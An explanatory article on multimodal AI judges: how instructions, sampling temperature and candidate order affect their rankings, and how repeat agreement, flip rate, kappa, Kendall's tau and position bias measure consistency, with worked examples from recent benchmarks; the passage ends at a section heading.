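# How the judge's instructions and the sampling temperature change a multimodal model's rankings

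## What a multimodal judge does and where its settings enter

A multimodal judge is an AI model that receives an image, a question about it and one or more answers, and writes a verdict on how good the answers are. The answers, called candidates, usually come from other AI models. Developers turned to these judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures mostly check how closely an answer matches a reference text.

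Besides the candidates themselves, three settings affect the verdict: the judge's instructions, the judge's sampling temperature, and the sampling temperature of the model that wrote the candidates. Sampling temperature is a number that controls how much chance enters the text a model produces. Whoever runs the judge chooses the first two settings. The three settings act at different stages of the ranking.

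### One photograph, four answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, printed a suitable case. The photograph shows a magazine with a line of Italian dates near the top, and the question asks for the year. Four models answered, and all four gave 2014:

- Answer A, from LLaVA, gives the year and nothing else.
- Answer B, from CogVLM, adds that the year stands in large, bold letters.
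- Answer C, from GPT-4V, quotes the line as "9 Maggio – 10 Giugno 2014", gives the dates in English and describes the line's colour and position.
- Answer D, from Gemini, quotes the line as "9 MAGGIO - 1 GIUGNO 2014" and translates the dates into English.

Two judges then ranked the answers. Gemini ranked them C, D, B, A. GPT-4V ranked them C, B, A, D and wrote that D misquoted the date. The two rankings share a winner and agree on four of the six possible pairs; they differ only in where they place D. Gemini wrote in its analysis that D said the event took place in Milan, a detail absent from the answer as printed.

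Five steps produce each of these orders. First, a model samples the candidates at the candidate temperature. Software then puts the photograph, the question, the candidates and the judge's instructions into one request. The judge writes its reasoning and verdict at the judge temperature, and a program extracts the verdict from that text. Finally, if there are several verdicts, a rule combines them into an order.

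The extraction step affects results. When GPT-4V's output broke the required format, Chen and colleagues sampled again and dropped the item after a second failure. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, counted an unreadable verdict as a wrong one. Under their rule, a judge's measured accuracy falls when it follows the instructions badly, even if its preferences are sound.

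### Three ways to ask for a verdict

A judge can score candidates one at a time, compare two, or rank a whole batch.

| Format | The judge receives | The judge returns | Ties | Requests for four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | one candidate | a number, often 1 to 5 | two candidates can get the same number | 4 |
| Pair comparison | two candidates | a winner | only if the instructions offer a tie | 6, or 12 with each pair in both orders |
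| Batch ranking | all candidates | a full order, best to worst | none in the 2024 benchmark | 1 |

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the judge returns a score $s \in [1,5]$ for one response, a relation $r_a \succ r_b$ for a pair, or a sequence $r_{\pi(1)} \succ r_{\pi(2)} \succ \dots \succ r_{\pi(K)}$ for a batch of $K$. The paper defines that sequence as the responses sorted by their scores. Chen and colleagues instead prompt the judge to rank the batch directly, and this ranking need not match the scores the judge would have given the responses separately.

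Each format needs its own rule for producing a ranking. Scores only need sorting, but they can tie. For example, four answers that all name the right year might well receive two 4s and two 5s. Comparing every pair of $K$ answers produces $K(K-1)/2$ verdicts, which can contradict one another. If C beats D, D beats B and B beats C, no order satisfies all three verdicts. The usual remedy is to count wins or fit a statistical model.

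The same kind of model turns verdicts on many questions into a ranking of the systems that wrote the answers. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WILDVISION*, collected human votes between pairs of vision-language models and fitted a rating $R$ for each one, so that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

GPT-4o had a rating of 1235 and GPT-4V had 1132, which implies that GPT-4o should win about 64% of their matches, but it won 77%. Each model's rating summarises all of its matches, so it need not predict the win rate against a particular opponent.

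### The 2024 benchmark and its main finding

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* was the first benchmark to test multimodal models as judges. Chen and colleagues took 4,414 image–instruction pairs from 14 datasets covering subjects such as captions, charts, mathematics and text in photographs. Six models produced about 17,000 responses, which the researchers divided into three groups, one for each format. Six of the paper's authors supplied the human judgments.

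GPT-4V was the strongest judge in every format. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.49 with human scores, where 1 is a perfect linear match. On pairs, it agreed with the human verdict 64% of the time with ties included and 77% without them. For batches, Chen and colleagues measured the normalised edit distance between the judge's order and the human order, where 0 means the two are identical. GPT-4V averaged 0.36.

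From these results they concluded that judges match people well on pairs and much less well on scores and batches. The three numbers don't establish that alone, because a correlation, a percentage and a distance aren't measured on the same scale. A second test, in which annotators said whether they agreed with each verdict, gives better support. They agreed with 79% of GPT-4V's pair verdicts, 70% of its scores and 62% of its batch rankings. For Gemini the figures were 72%, 68% and 47%.

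Even this comparison puts batch ranking at a slight disadvantage, because four candidates have 24 possible orders and an annotator may reject the whole order over one misplaced answer. The annotators also saw the judge's analysis, and a fluent analysis may have persuaded some of them. Still, the pattern held for both judges.

### What newer judges have changed

Judges have become more accurate. Laskar and colleagues tested 22 models on pairs of answers about images, taken from an earlier test set, VL-RewardBench, and translated into 24 more languages. GPT-5 picked the preferred answer 81.7% of the time in English and 81.3% on average over all 25 languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 40.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Such a low score is less surprising because the set is adversarial. According to *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), its 1,247 original pairs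 include only cases on which several smaller models had erred. Unreadable verdicts also counted as errors.

Some newer test sets also have judges compare more than two answers at once. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people rank eight models' answers to 240 questions about images, then gave judges four of the eight answers at a time. GPT-5 picked the best of the four in 87.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 72.9%, while guessing would succeed in 25%. GPT-5 was also one of the eight models that wrote the answers, so a bias toward its own style may have raised its score. On a similar test with videos, it reached only 50.1%.

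The candidates may now be images. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) includes text-to-image generation and image editing among its four tasks, with 1,000 expert-annotated pairs per task. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts on 75–80% of pairs and GPT-4o on 59%, while people did so on more than 90%. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe the best judge available today.

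Full rankings remain difficult, at least for small open models. Park and colleagues trained a judge with four billion parameters on sets of three answers: a correct one, one with a visual error, and one with errors in both vision and reasoning. The training reward was 1 for the right order, 2/3 or 1/3 for partly wrong orders, and 0 for the exact reverse. On the 2024 benchmark, training cut the judge's batch distance from 0.498 to 0.444, where lower means closer to the human order. Park and colleagues write that the judge outperforms most proprietary models at batch ranking, but their main results table gives lower distances for GPT-4V (0.361) and Gemini 1.0 (0.432).

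Some newer judges don't write a verdict. Yang and colleagues' model takes the image, the question and all the candidates in one sequence and outputs a number for each candidate. It samples no text, so it has no judge temperature. Presentation order can still matter, because each number can depend on the candidates that come before but not on those that come after. Yang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to counter this.

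### Instructions: the system prompt and the user message

A request to a chat model usually has two slots for text. The system prompt comes before the conversation and sets the model's role and general rules. The user message contains the task, here the question and the candidates, with the photograph attached. Judge instructions can go in either slot or both.

Chen and colleagues label a single sentence "system prompt", and in it they tell the model that it is a helpful assistant proficient in analysing vision reasoning problems. All the instructions for judging come after it: the task, the qualities to weigh, several warnings and the output format. One warning is about position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. The scoring template also describes each grade from 1 to 5.

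Laskar and colleagues printed their instructions as one block. It first gives the model the role of a strict and fair judge, then lists four criteria and requires a JSON object (a machine-readable record) with the winner and a brief reason.

Replacing one of these texts with the other would change the role, the criteria, the warnings and the format at once. Most studies of judge wording also vary the instruction as a whole and don't isolate the effect of the system prompt. Their results therefore apply to judge instructions in general and can't show whether the same words would act differently in the system prompt than in the user message.

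The criteria in a judge's instructions are the most obvious way for wording to affect rankings. Chen and colleagues told judges to weigh relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and granularity. The list used by Laskar and colleagues omits creativity and includes a warning against hallucinations and unsupported claims. In the magazine case, answer D gives more detail than answer B, but its closing date conflicts with the one in answer C. D's detail counts in its favor under both lists, though the explicit warning in the second gives a judge more reason to check the date. Only a test would show whether a particular judge would change D's rank.

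The instructions also specify the output format. The batch template shows the required format with the sample order A, B, C, D, and LLaVA copied that kind of sample order in 88.2% of its rankings. A newer scoring prompt, in *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), uses a scale from 1 to 10 and requires the judge to explain its reasons in detailed feedback before giving a score.

Other recent work puts more of the judging criteria in the instructions. *Omni-Reward* tests judges on preferences stated in free-form text, covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) uses separate criteria written by people for each prompt. A judge applying those criteria agreed with human annotators on 70.8% of judgments overall and 66.5% for images, although the annotators had never seen the criteria.

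### Two temperatures

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text roughly the length of a short word. Before each token the model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

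Suppose a judge is about to name the best answer to the magazine question, with only two letters in contention, C with a logit of 2 and D with a logit of 1. The judge writes C 73% of the time at $T = 1$, 88% at $T = 0.5$, and 62% at $T = 2$. At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the highest-scoring token. Temperature changes how often the judge writes D, but C remains more likely at every temperature in this example.

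This is more complicated when the judge writes an analysis before its verdict. Each word of the analysis is sampled in the same way and changes the logits for the words after it. If an early sentence happens to mention the misquoted date, D may lose most of its probability well before the judge writes its verdict letter.

The judge temperature controls how randomly the judge samples its output, after the four answers are fixed. The candidate temperature affects the text of the answers themselves. When one model answers the magazine question four times, a higher candidate temperature tends to make the answers more varied. The winner may then change because the judge is comparing different answers, even if the judge temperature is 0.

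The judge's temperature and the answering model's temperature are easy to confuse because papers often report a "temperature" without saying which one they mean, and the two values are sometimes the same. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4V at 0.9 both when it answered questions and when it judged. They ran two of the other answering models, Gemini and LLaVA-1.5, at 0.4 and 0, so the answers being compared came from different models at different temperatures. Laskar and colleagues set the judge temperature to 0 for every model that supports the setting, which implies that users can't set it for some judges.

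### Why some papers call the judge an oracle, and what the rankings are for

Papers on training sometimes call the judge an oracle. The term is common in active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program selects the examples most worth labelling and gets the labels from an outside source, the oracle. The oracle can be a person or a model, and its answers can be wrong, but the training procedure still uses them as labels. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in the text-only study *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, sampled two completions for each prompt and had GPT-4 judge which was better.

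Muldrew and colleagues then used the verdict on each pair as training data for direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred completion more probable and the other less probable.

Benchmarks also use multimodal judges. For their benchmark, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's answers to 500 questions about images with Claude 3 Sonnet's answers. The resulting ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from human votes, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

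A third use is best-of-N selection, in which one model writes N answers and the judge picks the only one the user sees. Hu and colleagues found that judges with higher accuracy on their benchmark also tended to do better at this selection.

These uses depend on different parts of a ranking. Gemini and GPT-4V both put C first in the magazine case, so best-of-four selection would have returned the same answer with either judge. But they ordered B and D differently, so training on that pair would have taught a model to prefer B with one judge and D with the other.

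## How the consistency of a judge is measured

Gemini and GPT-4V ranked the four magazine answers differently, but a single judge's rankings can also vary. GPT-4V may return a different ranking if someone sends it the same request twice. Reordering the answers or rewording the instructions may also change the ranking. Researchers measure these effects separately, and a judge can do well on one measure and badly on another.

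The results in this section come from four studies of judges that read only text. The formulas use only the verdicts, so they also work for multimodal judges, but the measured values may differ.

### Repeat agreement and flip rate

The simplest test sends each request twice, unchanged. If the judge returns verdict $v_i$ on item $i$ the first time and $v_i'$ the second time, then over $n$ items

$$\text{repeat agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[v_i = v_i']$$

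The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A judge that picks the same winner on 92 of 100 pairs has a repeat agreement of 0.92.

Repeat agreement detects random variation from either sampling or the servers that run the model. It does not detect a bias that affects both runs in the same way, so a judge that always answers "A" has a repeat agreement of 1.

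Flip rate extends the idea to many runs of one item. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines it for $N$ comparisons of the same two answers as

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

where $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ count the runs that ended in each verdict. If 50 runs give A 40 times, B 8 times and a tie twice, the flip rate is 1 − 40/50 = 0.20.

A flip rate is smaller than the chance that two runs disagree. Suppose a judge picks A in 86% of runs and B in 14%. The flip rate is 14%, but two runs give different verdicts 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

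The number of runs also affects the measured flip rate. A judge that picks A or B at random with equal probability has a true flip rate of 50%. With only three runs per item, at least two verdicts must agree, and the measured flip rate averages 25%. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore hard to compare.

The flip rate also doesn't reflect how the minority verdicts divide. Out of 50 runs, a split of 30 A and 20 B has the same flip rate as a split of 30 A, 10 B and 10 ties. Yagubyan adds the entropy of the verdicts, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of runs with verdict $k$. The entropy is 0.97 bits for the first split and 1.37 bits for the second.

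Yagubyan had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. The flip rate, which is the share of runs that differed from a question's most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. Most questions were much steadier, with median flip rates of 4% and 6% for the two judges, but each judge had eight questions above 20%. On one question, the most common verdict came up in only 22 of the 50 runs, a flip rate of 56%. A rate above 50% is possible only because a tie counts as a third verdict.

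These figures probably overstate the randomness in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. The order of the two answers also varied at random from run to run, so some of the flips may come from position bias rather than chance.

### Swapping the order of the candidates

Researchers measure position bias directly by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and checking whether the same answer wins. The position flip rate is the share of pairs on which the winner changes. The agreement after swapping is 1 minus this rate.

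This rate doesn't reveal which position the judge favours. A second number does:

$$\text{position bias} = \left|P(\text{first-placed answer wins}) - 0.5\right|$$

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 200 verdicts, and its winner changes with the order on 30 pairs. If it picked the first-placed answer both times on all 30, the first position wins 60 verdicts from those pairs and 70 from the other pairs. That is 130 of 200, or 0.65, so the bias is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15. If it instead favored the first position on 15 of the 30 pairs and the last on the other 15, the first position wins 100 verdicts and the bias is 0, although the judge was just as inconsistent.

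Chance can also change the winner after a swap. A judge that picks at random changes its pick on half of all pairs, even though it has no preference for either position. The position flip rate should therefore be compared with how often the winner changes across repeated runs in the same order.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran both tests on 17 judges at temperature 0. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 answer pairs with human verdicts, the small open model Qwen 3 8B changed its pick on 18.9% of pairs after a swap. When the order stayed the same, only 0.5% of its runs differed from the majority verdict, so nearly all of its instability came from position. GPT-5.4-mini had a position flip rate of 13.7% but a position bias of only 0.013, so its changes favoured the first position about as often as the second.

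Norman and colleagues report a position bias of 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Without ties, the formula can't produce a bias larger than half the position flip rate, or about 0.095 here. Ties or a different way of counting may explain the discrepancy, but the position flip rate is safer to rely on.

Position mattered more on harder material. The average position flip rate was 17.3% on JudgeBench (350 items labelled for objective correctness), compared with 9.9% on MT-Bench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was 25.3% on JudgeBench and 7.7% on MT-Bench.

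A benchmark that ignores the order of the candidates can give meaningless results. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that an early version of its benchmark placed the correct candidate first in every pair. Most judges then agreed perfectly between two wordings of the instructions, but this reflected the layout rather than the quality of their judgment. The current version shows every pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" is right only half the time. That judge would still agree perfectly between wordings, because that comparison keeps the order fixed.

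### Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

Two runs can agree often simply because the judge gives one verdict most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but each kept its own proportions of answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

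Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs twice, answers "A" 85 times in each run and agrees with itself on 90 pairs:

| | Second run: A | Second run: B |
|---|---|---|
| First run: A | 80 | 5 |
| First run: B | 5 | 10 |

Two unrelated runs with this mix would both choose A on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of pairs and both choose B on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. The lower figure of 0.61 is fair because, as the table shows, the second run confirmed only 10 of the 15 pairs on which the first run chose B. With the same 90% agreement, a judge that split its verdicts evenly between A and B would have a kappa of 0.80.

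A lopsided mix of answers lowers a judge's kappa even when the mix is correct, for example when A is the better answer in 85% of the pairs. Randomising the order of the candidates largely avoids this problem. If a judge answers "A" every time, $p_e$ is 1 and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

Ordinary kappa counts a change from 4 to 5 on a rating scale the same as a change from 1 to 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each difference by its square, so on a five-point scale a one-point change counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point change. In JudgeSense, Gemma 4 31B gave a summary the same rating under two wordings of the instructions 84.8% of the time, but its weighted kappa was 0.941 because most of the changes were small.

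Fleiss' kappa handles more than two runs. If $m$ runs give item $i$ verdict $k$ a total of $n_{ik}$ times, the share of pairs of runs that agree on the item is

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

The average of $P_i$ over all items replaces $p_o$. Chance agreement is $p_e = \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the overall share of verdict $k$.

Suppose the verdicts from five runs on each of four pairs split between A and B as 5–0, 4–1, 0–5 and 3–2. The values of $P_i$ are 1, 0.6, 1 and 0.4, which average 0.75. A received 12 of the 20 verdicts, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Fleiss' kappa is (0.75 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.48. The average flip rate for the same data is only 15%.

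A single kappa for the whole set doesn't show that two of these pairs were perfectly stable, or why the runs disagreed on the others. If the five runs used five different wordings, the formula would combine the effect of wording with ordinary chance.

### Separating the effect of wording from chance

JudgeSense addresses that problem with a subtraction. Each of its 880 items goes to the judge under two instructions that ask for the same decision. One pair of instructions asks whether a statement is "factually correct" or whether it is "accurate", and both require a yes or no. The judge also receives repeats of the same wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues then compute

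$$\Delta = \text{rewording agreement} - \text{repeat agreement}$$

If a judge gives the same verdict on 85% of items after rewording and on 95% after a plain repeat, rewording lowered agreement by ten percentage points (0.85 − 0.95 = −0.10). Without this correction, one might attribute all fifteen points of disagreement to the wording, including the five that appear when the wording stays the same.

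The subtraction works well when repeat agreement is high. When it is low, the result moves toward zero and can make a judge look insensitive to wording. The reason lies in the formula. For one item, let $p_k$ be the probability of verdict $k$ under the first wording and $q_k$ its probability under the second. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Two runs with the same wording agree with probability $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k^2 + q_k^2)$, averaged over the wordings. The difference is

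$$\Delta = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

If the first wording always makes a judge choose C on an item and the second always makes it choose D, $\Delta$ is −1 for that item. Suppose randomness instead makes the judge choose C 70% of the time under the first wording and 30% under the second. The wording still reverses the judge's usual choice, but rewording agreement is 0.42, repeat agreement is 0.58 and $\Delta$ is only −0.16. If a tenth of the items behaved this way and wording had no effect on the rest, the average $\Delta$ for the whole test would be −0.016 instead of −0.10.

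Bellibatlu and colleagues observed this with Claude Haiku 4.5. They had it rate summaries first through a direct connection, then through an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of fifty and offered no control over temperature. In the harness, rewording agreement fell from 0.792 to 0.560 and repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684. The gap between the two, which measures the effect of rewording, therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. A reader who saw only this gap would wrongly conclude that the harness had made the judge more stable.

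For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues report but don't interpret results with a repeat agreement below 0.90. This applied to 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. They chose the threshold after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the entire effect.

The floor has a drawback, because it selects results by one of the two numbers in the subtraction. For rating summaries, it changed the average from −0.158 to −0.181, which makes the largest effect in the study look larger. For judging the relevance of passages, it changed the average from −0.039 to −0.034. The study's main conclusions hold with or without the floor. Still, 0.90 is a practical cut-off and the distortion does not disappear there, so readers need to see repeat agreement next to the corrected figure.

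The last formula also implies that, apart from sampling error, $\Delta$ can never be positive and is zero only if the two wordings produce exactly the same probabilities. A large enough test will therefore almost always show a difference from zero, so Bellibatlu and colleagues ask whether the loss exceeds 0.02, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results.

### Comparing whole rankings

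When a judge ranks a batch, requiring two rankings to match exactly is too strict. Kendall's tau compares them pair by pair. For $K$ candidates without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{K(K-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and exactly reversed rankings have −1.

Four candidates form six pairs. If one run gives A, B, C, D and the next gives B, A, C, D, five pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau is also 0.67 if the next run gives A, B, D, C instead, even though this swaps only the bottom two candidates and the first change replaces the winner.

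The winner can be more stable when tau is lower. In the magazine case, the rankings by Gemini and GPT-4V have the same winner but a tau of only 0.33.

For best-of-N selection, agreement on the top candidate is more useful:

$$\text{top agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{both rankings of item } i \text{ have the same first place}]$$

Two random rankings of four candidates agree on the winner 25% of the time, so 70% agreement is weaker evidence of consistency than it would be with eight candidates. Agreement on the winner doesn't capture any change below first place, including changes that would alter training pairs.

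### Verdicts that no ranking can satisfy

A judge can repeat the same verdicts every time and still prefer A over B, B over C and C over A, so repeat agreement doesn't detect such cycles. One way to measure them is to count the sets of three candidates whose verdicts form a cycle. If a judge chooses at random in each of the three comparisons, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so the expected rate is 25%.

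*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with order swapping in a test called Sage, which needs no human labels. The test has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of each question's answers in both orders. The verdict $y_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $i$ wins when shown first against $j$, −1 if it loses and 0 if they tie.

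Their first measure is the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts:

$$\text{instability within a pair} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}]$$

Their other measure looks for the ranking, with ties allowed, that fits the judge's 30 verdicts best. It counts how many verdicts would have to change to match that ranking:

$$\text{order violations} = \min_{O}\sum_{i \neq j}\mathbf{1}[y_{ij} \neq p_{ij}]$$

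Here $O$ runs over all possible rankings and $p_{ij}$ is the verdict that ranking $O$ implies.

With three answers, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders has an instability of 0. It has two order violations, because removing the cycle means reversing one preference, which changes the verdict in both orders. A judge that always picks the answer shown first has an instability of 1 and three order violations, one for each pair. The number of order violations therefore reflects position bias as well as cycles.

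In practice, the changes needed to make a judge's verdicts fit a consistent ranking come mostly from unstable pairs, on which the judge gives conflicting verdicts. For the harder half of the test, Feng and colleagues had one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write all six answers to each question, so the answers were close in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 25.0% of these pairs, or 3.75 pairs per question. Each unstable pair requires at least one change, and the judge needed 4.08 changes per question in total, so contradictions involving more than a single pair account for at most 0.33. The count may also miss some cycles, because the calculation can keep whichever of two conflicting verdicts fits the ranking better.

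In the easier half, where six models of very different ability wrote the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was unstable on only 7.2% of pairs. GPT-5-Chat was unstable on 14.3% of the easier pairs and 43.6% of the harder ones. Only Gemini fits the statement in Feng and colleagues' summary that both leading models fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

When people judged the harder pairs, they gave conflicting verdicts on 33.2% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with the models' figures, because each model was compared with itself, while different people judged the two orders of each pair. The human figure therefore includes ordinary disagreement between people.

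To check that temperature wasn't causing the results, Feng and colleagues ran two Qwen models at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. On the harder questions, the smaller model's instability stayed between 37.8% and 37.9%, and the larger model's between 40.5% and 41.5%. The order violations also hardly changed. This is good evidence that the averages are steady for these two models, but it doesn't show that the individual verdicts stayed the same, because a judge could be unstable on different pairs at each temperature and still have the same overall rate.

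A separate test suggests that the instability comes mainly from position. Feng and colleagues sent 800 comparisons to a judge 20 times each and estimated that a single verdict matches the most common one at least 97% of the time. If the other 3% of verdicts differ by chance, chance would make at most about 6% of pairs unstable, but all thirteen models in the main test were unstable on at least 25% of the harder pairs.

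Sage also compares two of the judging formats. The judge scores every answer twice, and the answer with the higher average score should also win the direct comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, the two formats agreed on 77.7% of the easier pairs and 41.5% of the harder ones. Tied scores may account for some of the mismatches.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Inconsistent verdicts reveal errors, because a judge that prefers C to D in one order and D to C in the other must be wrong at least once. More consistent judges also tend to be more accurate. Across thirteen models, Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between instability within pairs and the error rate on questions with known answers. But a mistake that a judge makes every time does not lower its measured consistency.

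Three hypothetical judges can serve as examples: one picks by coin toss, one always prefers the answer placed first, and one always prefers the longest answer. They never declare ties, and the answers stay in the same order unless the test swaps them.

| Measure | Coin toss | Always first | Always longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Flip rate over many runs | about 50% | 0% | 0% |
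| Agreement after swapping | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa between two runs | about 0 | undefined | 1 |
| Average Kendall's tau between two runs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same winner out of four | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Cycles among three candidates | 25% | 0% | 0% |

A judge that always prefers the longest answer passes every consistency test, and a multimodal judge could pass them all without looking at the image. Only a comparison with correct answers or human verdicts would reveal these problems.

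Norman and colleagues made that comparison for 21 judges on three text-only benchmarks. They argue that raw agreement with human labels makes judges look better than they are, and that Cohen's kappa should be the main figure reported. Their kappa measures agreement between the judge and the human labels, not between two runs. The clearest case is RewardBench, a set of 2,981 answer pairs, each with a known preferred answer in a random position. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the label on 95.6% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.898. Qwen 3 8B agreed on 82.9%, for a kappa of 0.616.

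On MT-Bench the gap between raw agreement and kappa is much wider, at 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the cause, is too small to explain it. They put chance agreement at about one in three, because MT-Bench allows A, B or a tie. At that rate, a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, well above the 0.48 they report as typical. The gap more likely arises because the two measures cover different items. Raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, and judges may handle those pairs badly.

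Their repeat runs on JudgeBench show the difference between consistency and accuracy more clearly. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to Fleiss' kappa and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.979 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.974, so the two judges were almost equally repeatable. But Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the correct label on 95.6% of items, compared with 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B.

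## How rewording the instructions changes individual verdicts

Repeat runs show how consistent a judge is when the request stays the same. In practice the request varies, because each research team writes its own instructions. Two teams may ask for the same judgment in different words, or they may ask for different judgments without noticing. A changed verdict is a fault if only the words differ, but it may be correct if the task differs too.

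### Rewording the request and changing the task

The table gives one pair of instructions for each common kind of edit. The synonym pair comes from JudgeSense, the text-only benchmark that compares two wordings of each request. The other pairs are illustrative examples.

| What changes | One version | Another version | Should the verdict stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Which response is better? | Which response is of higher quality? | Yes |
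| Sentence order | Study the photograph. Ignore length. | Ignore length. Study the photograph. | Yes |
| Output format | Reply with one letter. | Reply with a JSON object holding one letter. | Yes |
| Criteria | Judge accuracy. | Judge accuracy and creativity. | Not always |
| Weight of the criteria | Accuracy and detail count equally. | Accuracy counts twice as much as detail. | Not always |
| Scale | Score from 1 to 5. | Score from 1 to 10. | The number may change, but the better answer should still score higher |
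| Reasoning | Give only the letter. | Explain your reasons, then give the letter. | Not always |
| Ties | Choose A or B. | Choose A, B or tie. | Only if one answer is clearly better |

Judges that see images need the same distinction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, state it formally for judges that look at pictures of a simulated agent and decide whether it completed its task. Let $s$ be what happened in the simulation, $\phi$ the way the request presents it and $\hat{y}$ the verdict. A reliable judge satisfies

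$$\hat{y} \perp \phi \mid s$$

In words, once $s$ is fixed, the verdict does not depend on the presentation, which includes the framing of the prompt, the order of the frames and the visual style. Zhang and colleagues add the requirement that the verdict must change from success to failure if a change in the simulation makes the agent fail.

Without that second requirement, a judge could pass by giving the same verdict every time. GPT-5.4 came close to doing so. Its verdicts were the same whether it received the frames as one composite picture or as separate images, but it recognised only 6% of the successful runs. GPT-4o recognised 28% from composite pictures and 78% from separate images. The wording of the instructions did not change in this comparison. Most of the published percentages match fractions of 18, so each is probably based on about 18 runs.

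A judge can also respond too little when the task changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a text-only test with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical dataset with grading criteria. A small model, Mistral 7B, rewrote each criterion to reverse its meaning, while the conversation and the answer stayed the same. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

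The paper counts every unchanged verdict as an error, which is too strict. An answer that never mentions a dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states an incorrect dose", so a careful judge would reject it both times. But such cases would have to be very common to explain rates this low.

Some edits that researchers describe as rewording also change the task. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a study of judges that grade software tool use, gives removing a "default to 1.0" instruction as an example of a minor wording change. Such changes can shift a judge's alignment score by 1 to 5 percentage points. But the "default to 1.0" instruction sets the judge's default score, so removing it changes the grading rule.

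Yagubyan compared two text-only prompts and described them as semantically equivalent. Two judges each evaluated 10 questions, with 20 runs per question for each prompt. The most common verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. One prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, so the changes may come partly from the judges working through the answers differently. Some may also be due to chance, since 20 runs don't always identify a judge's usual verdict when the verdicts are almost evenly split.

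The same problem can be harder to notice in the output format, because two formats that request the same information can differ in whether the judge reasons before its verdict. If a JSON object has a field for reasons and a field for the winner, the judge writes its analysis before its verdict only when the reasons field comes first.

### Why close calls flip first

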